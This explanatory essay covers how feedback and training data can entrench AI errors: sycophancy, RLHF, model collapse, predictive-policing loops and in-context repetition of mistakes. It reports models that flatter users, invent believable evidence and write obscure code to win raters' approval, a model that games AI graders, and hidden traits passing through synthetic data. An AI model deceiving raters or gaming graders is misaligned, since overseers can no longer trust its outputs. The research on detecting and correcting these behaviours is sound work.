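The comparisons themselves favour agreement only slightly. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human choices. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's collection of crowd workers' choices, 8.6 in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries. Much of this preference appeared where the user was right and agreeing was appropriate.

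But averages can hide important cases. When users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Agreeing with the same kind of mistake can therefore be rewarded in one dataset and penalised in another. This fits the covariance result, in which the effect of preference training on sycophancy depends on which replies score higher for each question. In the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested, agreement scored higher on only about a third of questions.

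The problem remains when AI judges replace people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model on the judge's scores. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed these values than when the instructions played them down. The effect is modest, especially since the researchers had chosen the values to produce it. Stressing randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

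They found a larger effect without any training. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. A chatbot's memory feature may supply similar information, which could explain why OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

### Is sycophancy still rising?

Recent measurements show no steady rise in sycophancy. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision, such as how to invest some money, and said which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the trend has been −0.24 percentage points a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

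Individual product lines can still get worse for a while. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini and found average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for 2.5 and 1.48 for 3.0. The increase from 2.0 to 2.5 was statistically clear but small, and 3.0 was no better than 2.0.

Users probably don't always want more flattery, either. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people make decisions, some with an ordinary chatbot and others with one instructed to be more sycophantic. With the ordinary chatbot, 62% of the arguments in the conversations supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% with the more sycophantic one. People found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o test, in which users liked a more sycophantic model. But OpenAI had changed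 several things at once, and people may enjoy some flattery without wanting the much larger amount in the experiment.

The ordinary chatbot's sycophancy didn't push people to extremes either. Without a chatbot, people who initially leaned in opposite directions made quite different choices. Talking to the ordinary chatbot brought their choices 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. The more sycophantic chatbot produced almost none of this benefit. The decisions were mostly standard economic ones, such as sharing money or forecasting share prices, so the result is weak evidence of how a chatbot would affect someone who wants permission to stop taking a medicine.

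## What if the people giving feedback cannot see the mistake?

Some raters choose a bad answer because they like it, and others because they can't tell that it is bad. One way to find out which is to give the rater the missing fact and ask again. For example, a rater might choose a kinder-sounding reply over a safe one without knowing that stopping an antidepressant abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms. If the rater switches to the safe reply after learning this, they had not seen the mistake, but if they keep their choice, they prefer the kinder tone. Clearer instructions, such as "put safety above tone", may change the choices of raters who prefer the tone, but they won't help raters who don't know which answers are wrong.

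Hiring more raters doesn't solve this. Averaging their ratings reduces the effect of ordinary disagreement, but if none of them knows about withdrawal, they will all make the same mistake.

Most people would be suspicious of a bare "yes, stop today". A chatbot could instead give the same advice with a false reason that sounds medical. Suppose a rater gives 1 to a reply that seems right and 0 to one that seems wrong:

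| Reply | Rater who knows about withdrawal | Rater who doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Right: "Don't stop suddenly. Ask your doctor about lowering the dose in steps." | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but convincing: "You're on a low dose, so your body has nothing to withdraw from. You can stop today." | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and unconvincing: "Yes, stop today." | 0 | 0 |

The second rater gives the right reply and the convincing wrong one the same score, so training favors neither. But a wrong reply scores a point higher if it is convincing, so training rewards better persuasion.

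Suppose the model starts with 60% right replies, 10% convincing wrong ones and 30% unconvincing wrong ones. Under the ideal reward formula with β at 2, the second rater's scores change these shares to 81%, 13.5% and 5.5%. The developer sees real progress because the model is right more often, but convincing wrong replies also become more common and rise from 25% to 71% of the errors. If raters trusted a confident wrong reply more than a careful right one, training would favour the wrong reply.

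### An experiment with real raters

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with people. They used two small open models with about 7 billion weights each. One answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (word fragments), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve set problems. Both tasks have known correct answers, so the researchers could check raters' beliefs against the truth.

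For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests available. They chose this rule after a pilot study in which people checked programs with an average of only 2.4 simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers the models gave before and after reinforcement learning with PPO, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for an answer to a reading question and ten for a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

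Training hardly changed how often the models were right, but raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. They also became worse at judging them:

| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Mistaken verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
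| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The raters in the first row ended up doing worse than chance, since a coin toss would be wrong half the time. Carelessness doesn't explain the change. Raters in the programming task spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's, and wrote slightly more tests.

The trained reading model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more believable evidence, including statistics. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied more on their tests. Some of its wrong programs passed all of a rater's three to five tests, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first one.

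When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. A similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing.

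### What later researchers disputed

The reading result now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reward models never saw the passage. They saw only the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the passage. The model being trained saw only the start of each passage. GPT-4o estimated that about 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question.

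A model in this position can do little but guess and argue well. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up with the general reward model, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then used a newer model, Llama 3.1, let it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full passage. This time training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model barely learned to beat chance, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the lost accuracy, but it can't be the only reason the original model's accuracy fell as its reward rose.

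The original researchers replied that the limited information was part of the design and reflected realistic conditions for human judges. Their first author pointed out that judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answered that those judges had other help and that the 2024 paper never mentions the restriction.

The critics reran one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. Nobody has shown that the raters weren't fooled. The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF would produce models that fool them, and the evidence that it would is now poor for the reading task. The experiment still shows what can happen when the scorer can't check an answer, like the rater in the antidepressant table who doesn't know about withdrawal. The programming result has had less scrutiny. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short there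 too, and a tight limit on program length may have encouraged dense code, but the critics didn't test how much this mattered.

They accept the general argument that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this study measures how strongly that incentive affects models in ordinary training.

### Checking answers with software

The most direct remedy is to replace the rater's impression with automatic checks, since neither confident comments nor tangled code will change their results.

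The tests have to be good, though. Suppose a program fails on 5% of possible inputs. Three randomly chosen tests would miss the fault 86% of the time. The full programming benchmark averages 34 tests per problem, and that many would miss it 17% of the time. Training makes weak tests even less reliable, because it favours any program that passes them, whether or not the program is correct. In one example from Wen and colleagues, the trained model's program passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The rater did catch the error in the original model's program, which passed 58.3% of the full set.

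Many important questions, including the antidepressant one, have no such test. In AI safety research, according to *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026), it is easy to measure how well a model resists attempts to get round its safeguards, but much harder to measure whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

### Models that point out flaws

A second model can read the answer and point out errors to the rater. For the convincing reply about a low dose, it might write, "People can get withdrawal symptoms at low doses too. Check the leaflet." The rater then only has to judge whether the criticism is right.

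There is good evidence that criticism written by AI models can expose errors people have missed. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. These models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. Reviewers preferred the models' criticisms to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. But the models also invented faults, which could mislead a rater who would otherwise have been right.

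A critic helps only if it flags wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose it flags 80% of the convincing wrong replies and 10% of the right ones, and raters always follow its advice. With the same starting rates and β as before, training then cuts convincing wrong replies from 10% to 3.7%, instead of raising them to 13.5%. If the critic flagged 30% of each, convincing wrong replies would still rise to 12.9%. A critic that learned from the same text as the chatbot may have learned the same false claims about withdrawal, in which case it won't flag replies that repeat them.

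In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using the same collection of passages as the disputed reading experiment. Human judges couldn't read the passage, but they could see quotations that software had verified. They chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Debate is probably the best solution for questions with a source to quote from, but it is less clear how it would work when the evidence is missing or uncertain. Wen and colleagues noted that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

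### Scoring each step

Raters can also judge the reasoning one step at a time. The convincing reply contains three steps: the user takes a low dose, so there is nothing to withdraw from, so it is safe to stop today. Only the second step takes medical knowledge to check, and a rater could look it up. Lowering the reward at that step also gives training a more precise signal than a single score for the whole reply.

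The best-known test, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), used maths problems. The OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human labels on individual solution steps and trained a reward model on them. When this model picked the best of many attempted solutions, its choice was correct on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct.

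Scoring each step suits maths because a careful reader can usually check whether one line follows from the last. Medical advice depends more on outside facts, and a rater who doesn't know them may approve every step. In the 2024 experiment, raters missed subtle errors about cause and effect in the misleading arguments, even though they could read the reasoning. Step scores also do little to catch omissions, because a missing warning isn't a step that raters can score.

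### Expert raters

Experts know more, and a pharmacist would reject the low-dose reply at once. But where the facts are less settled, experts often can't agree on which answer is better.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured this for AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

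Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the pair that researcher didn't talk to. Before discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, which were fewer than a fifth of the total. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work. Others arose because someone had misread the proposal, a mistake that talking to a colleague can fix.

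For the final test, the researchers kept 92 pairs of proposals that one expert had scored at least two points apart on a five-point scale, with strong confidence. They estimate that other experts would agree with these labels 77% of the time. This feedback is useful, but it covers only the clearest cases, and it took each researcher up to two and a half hours for every 15 proposals. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, so the experts could agree and still be wrong.

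### Where AI judges are weak

AI judges did worse than the experts on the same 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so most of the models were indistinguishable from guessing. The comparison somewhat favors the humans, who had discussed the proposals with a colleague, while the models judged alone.

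Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question in the prompt, even though they were instructed not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals were written for the same question.

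Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the best models on general tests of working independently.

This weakness doesn't extend to all research. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight AI research problems where they could run experiments and measure the results. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human expert's score with less than half the experimental computing, although the uncertainty was wide. The models designed experiments rather than judging other people's proposals, so the two tests aren't directly comparable. But running an experiment lets a model find out when its guess was wrong, which it can't do when choosing between two untried proposals.

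AI judges can also be targets of persuasion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at "going after what an AI grader will regard highly", even when the user wanted something else. This is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement, but it is what one would expect from a model trained against a judge that missed some of its mistakes.

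## When does an uncorrected error spread or grow?

An uncorrected error can spread or grow when a system's outputs influence the data that it or its successor later learns from. Otherwise, the error recurs at about the same rate. If a chatbot tells one person "yes, stop today" and nobody else sees the conversation, no later model learns from it. But the person might post the reply on a forum where a web crawler collects it, or the developer might train on the conversation.

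An error grows steadily from one model to the next only if something favours it, such as a reward or a biased choice of training examples. Reusing a model's replies as training data doesn't by itself make the error more common. If 2% of a model's replies are harmful, about 2% of a random sample used to train the next model will be harmful too.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents in unusual detail how the company's models developed a harmless habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few goblins asked for the check to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by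 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen "Nerdy", an optional personality whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

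The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs that mentioned these creatures higher, which no one had intended.

Mentions of goblins then spread to other settings. OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without it. The outputs also became training data. OpenAI searched the example answers it had used to train GPT-5.5 and found many containing "goblin" or "gremlin", as well as more mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons than expected.

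OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI then instructed the model in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention these creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

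OpenAI measured the increases, their concentration in Nerdy, the higher scores, the parallel rise during training and the creature words in GPT-5.5's examples. It inferred that the habit had transferred from Nerdy to other settings, which is plausible because the same weights produce every personality. But another cause that affected both Nerdy and the other settings could have produced the same pattern.

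The loop through reused examples is also an inference. OpenAI did not report training a copy of GPT-5.5 without the goblin examples, so it isn't clear how much of the increase came from them. It published relative increases but not the share of replies that mentioned a goblin.

A harmful habit could spread in the same way. Suppose a developer rewards a "supportive friend" personality, and the replies that score well often include "you know your body best". If the developer reuses those replies as training examples, the model could start saying the phrase to people who never chose that personality and are asking about antidepressants. The phrase would be harder to catch than a mention of goblins because it is harmless in most conversations, and a search for it would mostly return those.

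### Training on model-written text

Developers often train on model-written text deliberately, because human text can be scarce or expensive. For example, a small "student" model may learn from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Other model-written text enters the training data through web pages, where it can be indistinguishable from human writing. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out that this text may come from much earlier models as well as the previous one. A harmful reply can therefore reach a new model years after the developer corrected the model that wrote it.

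Model collapse is the loss of quality that can occur when successive models train on text from earlier ones. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes common patterns taking over, rare ones fading and outputs becoming more alike.

When each model trains on text written by the one before, rare information can disappear by chance. Suppose one in 1,000 of the first model's texts about antidepressants mentions that withdrawal symptoms can last for months, and the next model trains on a random 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions it. In that case, a model that only copies the frequencies in its training texts will never write the warning, and later models trained the same way can't learn it.

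Xie and Hu find that a training loop with no human text eventually produces only one outcome. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its original share. If 5% of the original texts advised stopping abruptly, one in twenty such loops would end up giving only that advice.

Real training sets are so large that chance alone would take a very long time to remove a common pattern, but the settings developers use to generate text can act much faster. When a model chooses between two words, a temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and then rescales them to add up to 100%. A word with a 5% chance then appears 0.28% of the time. If a second model learns from this text and uses the same setting, the word appears 0.0008% of the time. This would suppress a rare but correct warning in the same way as a rare piece of harmful advice.

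### What human text changes

A simple formula, for patterns that are still fairly rare, shows why fresh human text matters:

next rate = k × [(1 − s) × h + s × r]

The rate h is how often a pattern appears in human text, r is how often it appears in the current model's text, and s is the share of the training text that models wrote. The factor k is above 1 if each new model produces the pattern more often than it appears in the training text, and below 1 if it does so less often. When ks is below 1, r settles over successive models at k(1 − s)h / (1 − ks).

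Suppose a correct warning appears in 10% of human texts and each model underproduces it by a fifth (k = 0.8). Suppose also that harmful advice appears in 2% of human texts and each model overproduces it by a quarter (k = 1.25).

| Human share of training text | Correct warning settles at | Harmful advice settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8% | 2.5% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.9% | Keeps growing |
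| 1% | 0.4% | Keeps growing |
| 0% | 0% | Keeps growing |

Even a little human text stops the warning from disappearing, but in this example the harmful advice levels off only if people wrote more than 20% of the training text.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that collapse is inevitable for data that follow a bell curve if each generation replaces all the real data with synthetic data, and argues that keeping even 1% real data qualitatively changes the outcome. But a small share may not be enough to preserve quality. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) repeatedly retrained a diffusion model, a type of model often used to generate images, on artificial data with a known pattern. With 10% fresh data in each round, the outputs drifted steadily away from the pattern.

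According to *Context Collapse* (2026), earlier theoretical work proved that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1% result, because a model that stops improving with more data isn't necessarily getting worse with each generation. The term "collapse" covers both cases. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* defines it as doing significantly worse than a model trained on the same amount of natural data, and a model could meet that definition while remaining stable and useful. The same paper credits synthetic data with a central role in improving language models, so collapse is better understood as a risk of reusing synthetic data carelessly than as the usual result of training on it.

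Developers can slow an error's growth by keeping their old data and adding new text to it. Suppose 2% of the original human texts contain the harmful advice, and each model again produces it 25% more often than it appears in the training data. If each model's text replaces the previous training set, the share reaches 18.6% after ten rounds. If the developer instead adds ten equal batches to the original texts, the share in the full collection reaches only 3.3%. The share still rises, and *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes that accumulation prevents collapse only under certain conditions.

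### Filtering the text

Some researchers propose using watermarks, hidden marks in a model's output, to find synthetic text and remove it. Watermarks can't catch text from models that don't add them.

Developers can also keep synthetic data but check the answers. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a method that generates a large bank of questions each round and selects those that target the current model's weaknesses. A strong, verified labeller answers them. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and retrains the same original model, so faults in the previous version's weights don't carry over directly. But if the labeller's answers wrongly say that low doses never cause withdrawal, the method will add that mistake to the data every round.

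Some traits can get past a filter because they aren't visible in the text. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning" in which researchers gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. They then trained a student, the original model without that preference, on this data, and it came to prefer owls too. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different starting models. Xie and Hu warn that a student could pick up harmful traits in the same way. The experiments covered only one round of training, so it isn't known whether a trait would last through several.

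### Systems that learn only where they act

Data can also become skewed when earlier findings determine what gets reviewed next. Suppose a developer assigns human reviewers to the topics where past reviews found the most harmful replies. If those reviews covered overdoses but not antidepressants, the reviewers will keep finding problems with overdose advice and may never see the system answer "yes, stop today" to someone asking about quitting antidepressants.

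Researchers have studied this problem in predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to decide where to send patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) represents the records as balls in an urn, red for crimes recorded in neighbourhood A and black for those in neighbourhood B. Each day the software draws a ball at random and sends the only police officer to the matching neighbourhood. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. The other neighbourhood adds nothing to the records that day, however much crime it has.

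Suppose the urn starts with one ball of each colour, and the officer would find a crime every day in either neighbourhood. If the first draw is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so neighbourhood A has a 67% chance of the next visit. A second red raises this to 75%, and a third to 80%. After three days, half of all runs give one neighbourhood an 80% chance of the next visit, although the two have identical crime rates. The share of red balls eventually settles, but from this start it is equally likely to settle at any value between 0% and 100%.

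A larger set of old records makes A's share of the visits steadier but no more accurate. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, A will keep getting about 62% of the visits even if crime is equal.

When crime rates differ, the model eventually sends every patrol to the neighbourhood with more crime. Ensign and colleagues use the example of a 10% chance of finding a crime in neighbourhood A and an 11% chance in B. If half the balls are black, representing B, the next ball added has a 52.4% chance of being black, which matches B's share of the crime. But that chance rises to 62.3% when 60% of the balls are black, and to 90.8% when 90% are. It is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share keeps drifting upwards.

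With such a small difference, the drift is slow. On an average path from 50 balls of each colour, the officer would have to find about 7,100 crimes before B's share reached 60%, which would take over 180 years. Bigger differences in crime, more officers, or software that discards old records would speed it up.

The researchers also simulated two areas of Oakland, California, using 609 and 379 past drug incidents as the starting numbers of balls and estimates of drug use as the true crime rates. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, to imitate limited memory. Matching patrols to crime would mean sending 56.7% of officers to the first area, but over 1,000 days the allocation converged on sending all of them there.

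Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop because they also come from places without patrols. If reports and police discoveries count equally, the paper's formula gives the first area about 60% of patrols, which is much closer to 56.7%. But this assumes that people report crime at its true rate everywhere and that patrols don't affect how much they report.

### Correcting for where the police went

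Ensign and colleagues propose discarding a larger share of the records of crimes that police discover in the places they visit most. Suppose the police visit place A on 900 days and place B on 100, and find a crime on 10% of visits to each. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The software then discards 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, which leaves nine records for each place.

The same correction works when crime rates differ. If x is the share of visits that go to A, the two areas add records at these rates:

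A: x × (crime rate in A) × (1 − x)

B: (1 − x) × (crime rate in B) × x

Both contain x(1 − x), which cancels, so the ratio of the new records equals the ratio of the crime rates. In the simulations, the corrected urn moved towards the right shares. Predictions from PredPol, a commercial system whose algorithm the researchers also tested, kept fluctuating around the right shares.

Weighting each record would waste less data. Dividing A's 90 crimes by 0.9 and B's 10 by 0.1 gives 100 for each. Neither correction works if the police never visit B, and both can fail if officers record a larger share of the crime in one place than in the other. The developer in the chatbot example would similarly need reviewers to read some randomly chosen conversations, so that antidepressant questions could turn up.

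### Simulated cities and real patrols

The best-known evidence of runaway feedback in predictive policing comes from simulations. Lum and Isaac's 2016 study of Oakland, which Ensign and colleagues built on, ran PredPol's algorithm on drug crime records. According to the AI Incident Database, the study did not use predictions made for a real police force.

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) modelled 300 days of patrols in Baltimore. Predictive policing developed feedback loops, but so did hot spots policing, the simpler practice of sending officers to areas with many recorded crimes. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate over this period, but its bias grew faster, so it might do worse in the long run. In some versions, the bias led to over-policing of White neighbourhoods, unlike in the Oakland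 study.

Fewer studies have observed real deployments. The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) examined PredPol predictions and found disparities between richer and poorer communities. The reporters couldn't establish whether officers had followed the predictions or whether any particular arrest had resulted from them, so the data don't show a complete feedback loop.

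*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas that either an algorithm or a human analyst had chosen. Arrests were about twice as common in the algorithm's areas, but so was crime, and arrests per crime were no higher. The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days.

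This is good evidence against an immediate racial effect from switching to the algorithm, even though PredPol's founders ran the study. It is weaker evidence about feedback loops. The algorithm learned from reported burglaries and car crime, not from arrests, so it lacked the feedback from arrests that drives the simplest urn model. Semsar and colleagues also note that the analysis didn't examine where patrols concentrated after long use. Los Angeles dropped PredPol in 2020, and its police inspector general found too little data to show that the software had reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*.

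*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) is the most direct test of whether patrols change the data. It studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019 the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the software's inputs, which changed the areas officers were assigned to patrol. PredPol kept calculating areas from the old inputs in the background, so Jabri could compare similar places that officers were and were not told to patrol.

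Serious property and violent crime fell by about three incidents per 1,000 areas per shift, or roughly 30%. Calls about gunfire rose by just over 0.5 per 1,000, a large increase relative to the average of 0.49. Both were inputs to the software, so patrols reduced some of the records that would attract further patrols and increased others. Jabri couldn't see where officers went and didn't follow the effect through repeated rounds of prediction, so the study shows that patrols can affect the software's data, but not that they created a runaway feedback loop.

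There was weaker evidence that patrols also increased recorded traffic incidents, which officers often find by stopping drivers. The software didn't use traffic incidents to choose areas. If the jurisdiction had added them, each extra stop could have made another patrol in the same area more likely.

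## Why does a model repeat a mistake after being told about it?

Correcting a model in a conversation adds to its context but doesn't change its weights, and the mistake stays in the context too. If a model tells someone asking about their medication "yes, stop today," and they reply "That's wrong, the leaflet says to reduce the dose slowly," the model's next reply depends on both the bad advice and the objection.

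The mistake makes similar text more likely because language models learn from documents in which words, names and opinions recur. A leaflet that mentions sertraline once will probably mention it again, so repetition is often a good prediction. The correction has to outweigh this effect:

odds of repeating = original odds × effect of the mistake ÷ effect of the correction

Suppose the harmful reply has a 2% chance of appearing in a new chat, and that having it in the context multiplies the odds of a repeat by 20 (an invented figure). The odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so without a correction, the chance of a repeat is about 29%. A correction that divides the odds by 10 lowers that chance to 3.9%, still nearly twice the chance in a new chat. A correction that divides the odds by 50 lowers it to 0.8%.

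### Repeating an action that has just failed

In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured the two effects separately in AI agents, models that act by calling software tools. When a call fails, the software around the model normally adds the call and the error message to the context, then prompts the model to continue. The error message is a correction that is always true.

Gumaan tested six small models in a simulated office with tools for files, contacts and calendars. Each test stopped at a point where a call had failed, for example because a date was in the wrong format. Gumaan then compared the probabilities of four possible next calls: the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones. The failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 before the failure entered the context to 0.54 afterwards.

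To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had worked. The call's wording, which was still in the context, produced 83% of the effect on its own. The real error message made a repeat slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the faulty argument again. In a second set of tests, on faulty programs, the error messages did push the models away from the mistake, but the wording typically pushed them toward it about 61 times as strongly.

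Clearer messages therefore did little, and even one that named the argument the model should have used made no measurable difference. Telling the model not to repeat a failed call didn't make it less likely to do so either. Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect, and a note saying only that the first attempt had failed worked about as well.

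Gumaan also let one model, with half a billion weights, work through 24 tasks on its own:

| What happened after a failed call | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed in the context | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| The same, plus "do not repeat" | 24% | 17% | 58% |
| Software deleted the failed attempt | 80% | 67% | 33% |
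| Software replaced the call with a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |
| Software blocked the exact wording of failed calls | 8% | 12% | 42% |

Deleting the failed attempt caused the most repetition. It restored the exact context that had led to the mistake, and because the model always picked its most likely next word, it made the same call again. A chatbot that picks words with some randomness would repeat itself less often.

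Repetition fell from 31% to 24% with the "do not repeat" instruction, but the drop could be chance in so few tasks. The instruction did raise the number of completed tasks, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. The methods that reduced repetition most didn't help the model finish more tasks. When the software blocked one failed call, the model pasted fragments of the error message into the same call, which failed again.

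The largest of the six models had 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models behind leading chatbots. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger model. Extending a line through the results suggests the effect would reach zero at about 38 billion weights. However, leaving out a single model can change that estimate to between 20 and 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on it.

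### Larger models and models that reason first

Much larger models can also do worse after their own mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. Even with a constant error rate of 1% per step, a model would have only a 37% chance of getting 100 steps right, but the models' error rate rose as the task went on.

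To find out whether earlier mistakes were responsible, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. With a fully correct history, models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the conversation wasn't their main problem. They still did worse when the history contained errors.

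Models that reason before answering did much better. The reasoning versions of Qwen3, a family of open models, were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Reinforcement learning may also have made them less prone to continue a pattern. For models without reasoning, removing the earlier turns helped, while asking them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

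The difficulty of each step matters too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that Qwen3 models could keep an accurate count when each turn only added one.

Reasoning before answering doesn't always protect a model from its earlier mistakes. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) planted wrong answers in conversations as though the model had given them, then asked the same question again. They tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could reason for up to 2,048 tokens before answering. On problems about shapes, accuracy fell in all three models, by 37% on average. On programming problems, it fell by 36%.

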